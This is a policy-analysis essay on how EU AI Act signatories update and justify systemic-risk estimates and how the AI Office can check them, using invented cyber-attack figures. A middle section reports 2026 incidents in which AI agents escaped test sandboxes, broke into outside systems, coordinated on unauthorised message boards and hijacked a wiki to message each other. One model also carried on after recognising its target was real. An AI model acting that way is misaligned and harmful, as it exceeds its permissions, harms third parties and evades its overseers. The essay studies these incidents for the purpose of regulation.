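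Anthropic has given several reasons for not committing to numbers, mainly that AI is changing too fast. In its policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It therefore asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It concedes that with this approach, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

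An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale, meant to ensure that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

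Judging capabilities has also become harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments are a weak basis for a precise percentage.

Some thresholds do contain numbers. In its current policy, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would become 81-fold. These figures define a capability precisely, but they don't estimate the harm that would follow.

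These reasons are persuasive against fixing a particular test years in advance or publishing a single percentage, but weaker against publishing a range. If Anthropic can distinguish "very low" from "low", and "unlikely" from "somewhat unlikely", it must have some idea of where the boundaries lie, and it could publish them and say how uncertain they are. Anthropic itself has said that its Risk Reports "quantify risk".

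## Revising an estimate after release

Anthropic avoids numbers mainly because AI is changing too fast, but that reason applies equally to estimates in words. A rating of "low" given in March may be wrong by September. The Code therefore requires signatories to keep checking their estimates for as long as the model is in use, and to redo them when the old reasoning no longer holds.

### When a signatory must redo the estimate

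Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires an updated Model Report when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The drafters give five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the signatory listed in advance, under Measure 7.2, has come true;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially;
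- people are using the model, or building it into other products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because old tests turn out to be a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory.

In an update, the signatory repeats the full assessment, including the estimate, except for parts that still hold. If the signatory itself changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory normally has five days to send the AI Office a first incident report, but it has no fixed deadline for deciding whether the breach changes its estimate.

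A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

The exception for unchanged models applies even when the outside world has changed. In the invented example, a doubling of serious attempts would double the expected number of €500 million attacks, but the six-month rule would not require an update. The signatory would have to update only if one of the other grounds applied, such as a condition it had listed in advance. The sample estimate in words set that condition at a tripling of attempts, so a doubling would not meet it.

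### What monitoring has to collect

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release for information on its capabilities, tendencies, and effects, and on what its setting allows it to do. A signatory whose own products run on the model must monitor it there too. The measure lists eleven example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of malware collections and public forums. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method.

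The provider must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to that version's written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing the last version informs the estimate by showing how much help attackers would get if they defeated the safeguards.

In the invented example, monitoring could provide counts for several stages of an attack.

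| Stage (invented example) | Expected in a year | Where a signatory could look |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 20 | Malware collections, forums, infrastructure operators |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 8 | Usage logs, breaches of the terms of use |
| Successful attacks of any size | 0.64 | Incident reports, infrastructure operators |
| Attacks causing at least €500 million of damage | 0.064 | Public records |

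A company's counts of misuse will usually be too low. Attackers who get past a filter are almost by definition harder for the company to notice, and the company cannot log what people do with a stolen copy of the model on their own computers.

### Updating the invented example

To update the estimate of 0.064 events a year, the signatory has to state how uncertain it is about that rate. A common way to do this is with a gamma distribution, which shows how plausible each possible rate is. With a shape parameter of 1, rates near zero are the most plausible, and higher rates are steadily less so. If the mean is 0.064, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 0.003 and 0.19.

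This starting belief (the "prior") carries the same weight as 1 event in 1 ÷ 0.064, or about 15.6, years of observation. The signatory updates it by adding what it has since observed:

new mean = (1 + events observed) ÷ (15.6 + years observed)

One event in the first year raises the estimate to 2 ÷ 16.6, or about 0.120, nearly double the starting value. A year without one lowers it only slightly, to 1 ÷ 16.6, or about 0.060. Halving the estimate would take almost 16 years in a row without an event, and the signatory would have replaced the model long before then.

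The rating in words would stay the same in either case. The chance of at least one such attack in the next year would be about 11% after an event and just under 6% after a quiet year, and the signatory rates any chance from 5% to 20% as "possible".

The size of the change depends on how confident the signatory was in its original estimate. With a shape of 4 and the same mean, one event would raise the estimate only to 0.079. The signatory needs to record the shape in advance, because otherwise it could play down almost any incident by claiming afterwards that it had been very sure. The formula assumes that the true rate stays constant. Since AI and its users change quickly, data from older years should get less weight.

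These figures are for the total rate. The added rate of 0.024 is harder to update because finding the model's output on an attacker's computer would not show whether the attack would have happened without the model. In the example, attackers would have had the model's help in about 63% of the €500 million attacks, but only about 38% of all such attacks would not have happened without it.

### Near misses and intermediate steps

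Suppose two signatories start from the same beliefs, and in the first year one attack succeeds but causes only €100 million of damage. The first signatory counts only attacks that cause at least €500 million of damage, so it ignores this one and lowers its estimate to 0.060 a year. The second counts all successful attacks. It started by expecting 0.64 a year (again with a shape of 1) and now expects 0.78. If one success in ten still reaches the €500 million threshold, its estimate for attacks of that size rises to 0.078 a year.

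The smaller attack is also slight evidence that successful attacks rarely reach €500 million. If the one-in-ten figure is given as much weight as evidence from ten past attacks, the estimate rises to 0.071 instead. With no successful attacks, it would fall to 0.039, a much larger drop than a year without a disaster justifies by itself.

Earlier steps provide still more data. Suppose attackers get past the safeguards in 14 of 20 attempts, when the signatory expected 8. If the signatory gives its original estimate of 40% the weight of ten observed attempts, the new estimate is (4 + 14) ÷ (10 + 20), or 60%. The added rate then rises by half, from 0.024 to 0.036, even though none of the attempts led to a successful attack. For rare disasters, nearly all the usable evidence in the model's lifetime will be of this kind.

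A count of near misses depends on how hard people look and whether they report what they find. Under Measure 9.2, signatories give the AI Office data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, but Commitment 9 sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself.

In 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that an incident with no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI said the AI community does not yet have "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). A later rise in reported near misses could therefore mean more danger, better reporting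 or both.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

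METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report (METR, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. One warning had come in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using such a board. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

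The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, three in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One model recognised that its target was real and continued, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped.

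The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The cluster of incidents that became public in July therefore partly reflects when they were discovered rather than when they happened.

### What the incidents should do to the estimates

Neither company reported damage close to €500 million. Under the definition in the hypothetical example, 2026 would so far count as a year without a disaster, so a signatory that counted only disasters would lower its estimate of cyber risk.

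OpenAI's incident is better evidence about two of the inputs. It showed that models could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in real systems, which answers some doubts about whether success at hacking puzzles carries over to real attacks. If a signatory with a similar model raised its figure for attackers' success with help from 5% to 8%, the added rate would double from 0.024 to 0.048, just under the invented limit of 0.05 before any safety margin. The incident provides little information about how many criminals will attempt an attack or how often they will get past a released model's safeguards.

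It also revealed a route that the example left out. All 20 attempts in the example begin with a human attacker, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Changing the existing inputs can't account for this route, so the signatory has to add a branch to its risk model. Suppose it expects two escapes a year and thinks that one in 200 would cause a €500 million attack on EU infrastructure. The new branch contributes 0.01 events a year, all of which count as added risk. This raises the total added rate to 0.058 events a year, which is over the limit.

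The effect should be larger for loss of control, because estimates of that risk were based on almost no real cases. The pathway might have four steps: agents exceed their permissions, people fail to notice or understand, people can no longer stop the agents, and severe harm follows. OpenAI's incident is direct evidence for the first two steps but weaker evidence for the others, since staff could still stop the runs once they understood what was happening.

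An estimate for the released product should change less than one for internal testing. OpenAI later found that the setup of its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but they were not running on those evaluations. An estimate that assumes a safeguard reduces risk therefore has to include the chance that the safeguard is not switched on.

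Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). This is a reason to revise an estimate of misaligned behaviour less. It matters less for an estimate of harm to outsiders, who suffer the same break-in whether the model or a badly configured test caused it. The models used only basic techniques, so the incidents are more evidence of poorly defended targets than of new hacking ability.

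Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs also makes it possible to calculate an incident rate, which is rare in this field. Three incidents in that many runs is about one per 47,000, or 21 per million. But that rate reflects one set of faulty test environments, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations as soon as it found signs of a problem. The rate is a starting point for similar tests elsewhere and cannot simply be applied to public use. The newest model stopped, but as Anthropic cautions, three cases are too few to justify lowering an estimate on that basis.

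OpenAI's report gives no probability for loss of control or cyber harm, either before or after the incident. The company called the incident a "warning shot", said that current models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also said that its coming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Anthropic's July report gives no revised probability either, although the company wrote that it needed to change how it models such threats. Anthropic did raise its misalignment rating to "low" in August, partly because of the incidents. Either company may have given the AI Office a revised estimate in confidence.

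### Whether the AI Act covers incidents in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the exemption applies when a test that was supposed to be sealed off reaches real systems, as MLex (2026) reports.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark to Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never on sale, which supports his view.

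The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. It is reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) as saying that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, depending on the case. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around agents that escape.

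Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that the exemption ends at any deployment, including deployment inside the company. A model that staff use for their daily work would then lose the exemption. It is less clear whether a research model under evaluation would lose it, since Apollo also reads the exemption as covering experiments before deployment.

The text of the exemption supports Scannell's position as long as a model stays in the laboratory. The Commission's position becomes more plausible once the model breaks into other companies' systems, but no court has decided the question. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately does not provide legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such escapes. The Commission may soon test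 its reading. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The dispute affects the duty to revise an estimate less than it affects the power to punish the escape. Under Measure 7.6, near misses involving "a similar model" are grounds for an update. A signatory that sells a model similar to one that escaped from its own or a competitor's laboratory has to consider whether its estimate still holds, even if the escaped model was never for sale.

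## How the AI Office can check an estimate

The AI Office receives each new or revised estimate and has to judge whether the signatory did the work properly. It must test the estimate using the signatory's documents, the model and the opinions of other experts. It cannot wait to see whether the harm occurs, because even a bad estimate of a rare harm will usually look right for years.

### What the reviewer starts with

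Under Measures 7.2 and 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Model Report contains:

- the risk estimates and a justification for them;
- the results of the risk modelling;
- the signatory's assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other products;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
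- the reasons for proceeding, including details of the safety margin;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

The signatory has to describe the results of its risk modelling, but a reviewer will often need more than that. The Code does not explicitly require the signatory to hand over the risk model or each expert's answers. Under Measure 10.1, the signatory must keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a method, and show them to the AI Office on request.

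A model can also be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives its developer's estimates. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late and send an interim report first. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding but need not include the estimates.

Five samples from an evaluation are likely to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. Suppose a hacking test understates the model's ability because a software tool crashes during some runs. If the tool crashes in 20% of runs, five random samples have a 67% chance of including at least one crash. If it crashes in 5% of runs, the chance is 23%, and a reviewer would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it would do well to choose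 the runs itself.

### Powers since August 2026

Four articles of the AI Act give the Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, its main powers over providers:

- Article 91 covers requests for documents and information.
- Article 92 covers evaluations of a model, either because the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks.
- Article 93 covers requests to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
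- Article 101 covers fines for intentional or negligent breaches, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing to supply information. The first request may not carry that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

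The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare for the test.

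In the invented example, such access would let the AI Office test two of the four main inputs: how often attackers get past the safeguards, and how much the model's help improves their chance of success. The AI Office would instead need data from infrastructure operators, national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency to test the other two inputs, the number of serious attempts and the share of successful attacks that cause €500 million of damage.

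Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm and the Commission has provisionally found a breach, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Investigative steps interrupt this period. If a careless estimate comes to light only after a disaster in the sixth year, the Commission could be too late to fine the provider.

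### Enforcement so far

According to Mätzler, the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that they went to some developers of the most advanced models. They covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use after release. Answers about access and monitoring would help a reviewer judge the inputs to a risk estimate, though none of these topics is risk estimation. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions on Article 55, and those questions may have covered their estimates.

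In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

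The Commission's follow-up questions in November related more closely to the estimates. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and practices as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) describes the same concern among EU officials.

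The AI Office can check an estimate by asking how the company's risk assessment changed after incidents. The company has to explain why it learned nothing about the risk from them if the assessment stayed the same, or what "very low" and "low" mean if it moved from one to the other.

The Commission had not announced any finding by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

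The Commission does not appear to have published guidance or a template for systemic risk estimates either. It has drafted a template for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Uuk notes that the consultation on it runs until 15 January 2027. If every signatory filled in a similar form for systemic risks, giving the event, the period, the baseline and the main inputs, most of the checks below would be much quicker.

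### Staff and outside experts

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives a similar figure for all AI Office staff working on AI safety.

If ten providers each sent three reports or updates a year, with one estimate for each of the four compulsory risks, the AI Office would receive 120 estimates a year, or about one every two working days. It could check the definitions and calculations in all of them, but could convene a second group of experts for only a few estimates.

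The AI Office has some outside help. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises on evaluation methods and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists methods of risk assessment among the members' areas of expertise. In November the panel discussed the scope of its first work, which concerns evaluations and areas that include all four of the Code's compulsory risks.

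Three panel members (Samwald, Bengio and Anderljung) were among the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the Code's safety chapter. They know what the drafters meant by "state-of-the-art" estimation, but the AI Office would also want reviewers with no stake in the Code's approach.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them, for example on computing use and evaluation results. A risk estimate is harder to verify than these, because a second team cannot rerun a year to count the attacks in the way it can repeat a test.

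### Checking the definition and the arithmetic

To test a definition, the AI Office could give two officials the same list of past cyber attacks and ask each which ones would count. If the event is defined as "serious cyber misuse", their answers will probably differ, and the estimate then fails regardless of its probability. With the definition in the invented example, the officials should disagree only about attacks whose damage is uncertain.

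The AI Office can then recalculate the result. The inputs in the example give a 6.2% yearly chance of at least one attack. If the signatory reported 2% from the same inputs, it either made a mistake or adjusted the result without explaining why.

Contradictions between parts of a Model Report are harder to spot and may be more common. For instance, a signatory might assume in its risk estimate that attackers get past the safeguards 10% of the time, but report in its evaluation results that outside testers succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts. The signatory may have a good explanation, such as a filter it added after the test, but then it needs to show that the filter works.

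A reviewer also needs to find the inputs that could reverse the decision. In the example, one of these is attackers' success rate with the model's help. The signatory estimates this rate at 5%, and the added risk would exceed the signatory's limit if the rate were above 8.25%. The evidence for the 5% figure therefore matters more than extensive results on other questions. The estimate fails this check if the only support for that figure is a sentence such as "our experts considered a higher figure unlikely".

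### Asking a second panel

If the deciding input is based on judgement, the AI Office can give a second group of experts the same scenario and evidence, without the first group's answers. If the second group puts the success rate with help at 9% instead of 5%, the same model is over the limit.

Some disagreement between the groups is normal, but a gap that would change the decision is a warning sign if the signatory did not disclose it. The AI Office would then need to find out why the groups differ. If they interpreted the same evidence differently, as in SaferAI's malware trial, an experiment might settle the question. If they pictured different attackers, the signatory's scenario was too vague, and consulting more experts would not help.

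Two panels that read the same benchmark results and the same published risk model may also agree because they share a mistake, so the second panel should include people who have defended or attacked real networks.

The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators without a new selection procedure. Under its implementing act, when the Commission appoints any outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but many of the people who know most about testing these models have worked for the companies that make them.

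### Scoring the experts

A second panel shows whether experts agree, but not whether either panel estimates accurately. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing this. Each expert answers the questions whose answers nobody knows, plus about ten "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about nine in ten true answers will fall between the low and high values, with half of those on each side of the middle value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match this pattern as badly as this expert did or worse.

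Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten questions. The first expert's ranges miss one answer, and the other nine answers fall four below the expert's middle value and five above it. This expert scores about 0.68. The second expert's ranges miss five answers, two on the low side and three on the high side, and the other five split three and two around the middle value. This expert scores about 0.01 and is almost certainly overconfident.

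An expert could pass the calibration test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. Each expert's weight in the combined estimate is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

For cyber risk, seed questions might ask how many ransomware attacks on EU hospitals a public database recorded last year, or how many of 50 professional testers got past an earlier model's safeguards. The main objection to the method is that people can answer such questions well and still be bad at foreseeing a new kind of attack, so a high score is limited evidence that their forecasts are reliable. A low score is more informative, because someone who is overconfident about last year's attacks is unlikely to be well calibrated about next year's.

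Reputation is a poor substitute for a score: generalist forecasters beat the subject experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of laboratory skills.

The AI Office can ask whether a signatory tested its experts on questions with known answers and how they scored, although the Code does not require such tests. If the true answers often fell outside the experts' ranges, the signatory should widen the range of its final estimate and apply a larger safety margin.

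### Comparing providers

Unlike companies and outside researchers, the AI Office receives Model Reports from every signatory that places a model with systemic risk on the market, so it can compare signatories' estimates of the same risk. In the following invented case, two signatories have equally capable models, but one estimates eight times as much added risk as the other.

| Input (invented) | Signatory A | Signatory B |
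|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 5 |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | 40% | 20% |
| Success rate with help (2% without it) | 5% | 5% |
| Successes that reach €500 million | 10% | 10% |
| Added attacks a year | 0.024 | 0.003 |

B may have better filters, so the difference could be real when it estimates that half as many attackers get past its safeguards. But the number of attempts depends mostly on how many criminals and states are attacking European infrastructure, which is the same for both companies, so either one company's figure is wrong or they are counting different things. For example, B may be counting only attackers who would choose its model. If B used A's figure of 20 attempts, its added risk would be 0.012, which is half of A's instead of an eighth.

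B fails the test if it cannot explain where the figure of 5 came from. The AI Office has to keep A's report confidential, but it can ask B for its reasons without revealing A's number. It could also publish a common range for inputs that do not depend on the model and ask signatories to justify any departure from it. Similarly, European bank supervisors require every bank in a stress test to apply the same economic scenario.

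Two companies can give similar estimates that are both wrong. If they know the AI Office will compare their estimates, they have a reason to copy each other's inputs, especially the low ones.

### Scoring forecasts of the next tier

Under Measure 1.1, the signatory also forecasts when its models will pass the next tier. The AI Office can score these forecasts within a few years, much sooner than it could score a forecast of a rare disaster.

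Suppose a signatory gives early (10%), middle (50%) and late (90%) dates for reaching each tier, as in METR's template. If its forecasts are well calibrated, it will reach about one tier in ten before the early date and about half before the middle one. A signatory that reaches two of its four tiers before their early dates has probably been underestimating its progress. If the four forecasts were well calibrated and independent, this would happen only about 5% of the time.

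The arrival dates of the four tiers are unlikely to be independent, because one advance in training could bring them all forward. Pooling forecasts from several companies gives more data but doesn't remove this problem, since the whole industry may be surprised together. The Code also lets signatories use forecasts they produced jointly. If many tiers arrive earlier than forecast across the industry, the AI Office would have good evidence of a shared bias but weak evidence about which company forecasts best.

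Companies can also make their forecasts look better than they are. A range from 2027 to 2045 will almost certainly contain the right date, so the scoring has to penalise wide ranges. A company could redefine the tier when a model is about to pass it, so the reviewer would need to score the forecast against the old definition.

A good record here shows that the company understands how fast its models are improving, but not that it can estimate the harm they would cause. A company that regularly reaches tiers earlier than it predicted needs a larger safety margin for improvements after the assessment.

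### Why quiet years reveal little

The absence of a €500 million attack so far is only weak evidence for a signatory's low estimate. If the true rate is 0.064 a year, the chance of five years without such an attack is e^(−5 × 0.064), or 73%. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is still 53%. A reviewer who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after five years without an attack, give the lower rate a probability of only 58%.

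It would take about 47 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. An attack would not settle which rate is correct either, since the chance of at least one in five years is 27% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher.

Bank supervisors have far more data. Under the international Basel rules, a bank that uses its own model for trading risk must estimate a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors compare this estimate with the results of the latest 250 trading days. If the model is correct, losses should exceed the estimate on about 2.5 of those days. If they exceed it on five or more, the bank faces higher capital requirements. At ten or more, supervisors generally presume that the model is faulty.

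Even this test is imperfect. If days are independent, a correct model has an 11% chance of five or more such days in a year. A model that understates their frequency by half has a 56% chance, so the test misses it 44% of the time. But the supervisor gets another 250 results the following year, while the AI Office gets only one for attacks on infrastructure.

The bank test also covers only ordinary bad days. A model can pass it and still be very wrong about a crash that happens once in 20 years, which is closer to what signatories have to estimate under the Code.

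The AI Office can get closer to the banks' position by testing the inputs to an estimate instead of the final result. Suppose the signatory claims that attackers get past its safeguards 40% of the time, and the AI Office commissions 50 test attacks. The chance that 28 or more succeed is about 2% if the claim is right and about 77% if the true rate is 60%. The testers would have to work separately and use different methods, because 50 attacks using the same technique would count as a single result.

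### Which tests work on words

Many of these checks also work on a qualitative estimate, provided the signatory has defined its words and given its reasons.

| Test | "Low", undefined | "Possible (5% to 20%)", with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two officials apply the definition | Works if the signatory has defined the event | Works if the signatory has defined the event |
| Recalculate the result | Impossible | Shows whether the inputs lead to the right band |
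| Find the deciding input | Possible only if the reasons are detailed | Works |
| Ask a second panel | Both panels may say "low" and mean different things | Works |
| Score the experts | Impossible from the word alone | Works if the experts also answer seed questions |
| Compare providers | Misleading, since scales may differ | Works, but hides differences within a band |
| Score tier forecasts | Works, because these are dates | Works, because these are dates |

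An estimate can define an event clearly but leave its probability vague. If a signatory rates the chance of a €500 million attack as "low", the reviewer knows what event to look for but not how much such an attack would count against the estimate.

The reviewer would therefore first ask the signatory what range "low" stands for. If the signatory cannot give one, the reviewer can still examine the evidence for each step of the attack, but cannot test whether the evidence supports "low" rather than the next rating up.

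### Whether a "low" rating can break the law

Neither the Act nor the Code defines "low", so the Commission would struggle to prove that a "low" rating is unlawful. It could more easily challenge the reasoning behind the rating. If a signatory never considered severity, ignored a serious incident or cannot explain why it chose its method, the Commission could argue that the signatory did not assess the risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires. The Commission could fine the signatory only for breaching the Act, not for breaching the Code.

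A rating could also be misleading. Suppose a company's experts put the yearly chance of a €500 million attack at 15%, and the company answers a formal question about that chance with only the word "low". Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request, but it less clearly covers a Model Report that the company sent under the Code without a request. The AI Office therefore has a reason to ask formally for an estimate even if it already has the Model Report.

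The Commission can act on the risk without proving either kind of fault. If its own evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can use Article 93 to request further safeguards. The same article also covers restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission may therefore find it easier to overrule a "low" rating than to punish a company for it.

In extreme cases, checking the rating is almost the same as checking the reasoning. If tests showed that a model could shut down a national power grid for anyone who asked, no sound reasoning could support a rating of "low". Most disputes will be less clear, and a company could reply that competent experts disagree. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, but it has not yet ruled on a systemic risk estimate.

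### Two invented estimates under review

The first signatory writes:

> We assessed the risk of serious cyber misuse as low. The model performed below expert level on most of our hacking tests, and our safeguards blocked 96% of harmful requests. Our experts agreed with this rating. Our earlier models have not caused a serious incident.

This estimate fails almost every check. It doesn't specify an amount of damage, a period or a place, and "low" could refer to the total risk or the added risk. The 96% is a share of test requests, so it is of little use for judging whether an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. "Most" implies that the model reached expert level on some tests, and those are the tests that matter. The experts may have agreed on a word while disagreeing about the probability, and the absence of incidents is weak evidence.

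None of this proves that the risk is high. The reviewer would ask for the definition of the event, the range that "low" stands for, the results of the tests on which the model reached expert level, and each expert's individual answers. If the signatory has no such records, the AI Office would have reason to doubt that the signatory used a state-of-the-art method.

The second signatory writes:

> We estimated the probability that at least one cyber attack on critical infrastructure in the EU will cause €500 million or more of damage in the next 12 months. It is about 4% without our model and 5% to 10% with the model and its safeguards. We think one such attack in 20 would cost more than €5 billion. We expect 20 serious attempts a year. Outside testers got past the safeguards in 20 of 50 attempts, so we assume attackers get past them 40% of the time. When they do, the model's help raises their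 chance of success from 2% to about 5%, with a plausible range of 3% to 10%. This range comes from six experts, whose combined 90% ranges contained the answers to 8 of 10 test questions. We have not tested it in an experiment. We assume that one success in ten causes at least €500 million of damage. We would reassess if serious attempts doubled, or if a study put the success rate with help above 8%.

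A reviewer can recalculate this estimate and get the same numbers. The 50 test attempts are consistent with a true rate of roughly 28% to 54%, which would put the added risk between 0.017 and 0.032 attacks a year. Two misses in ten test questions are no cause for concern. The reviewer would still ask where the figure of 20 attempts came from. Given the incidents of 2026, they would also ask why the estimate leaves out attacks that an escaped AI agent starts without a human attacker.

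The weakest input is the success rate with the model's help, because the added risk is below the signatory's limit at the low end of that rate's range and above it at the high end. If the AI Office has the resources to put only one question to a second panel, it should choose this one. The Office could accept the estimate as adequate and still object to the release, because the signatory has not shown that its safety margin covers the upper end of the range.
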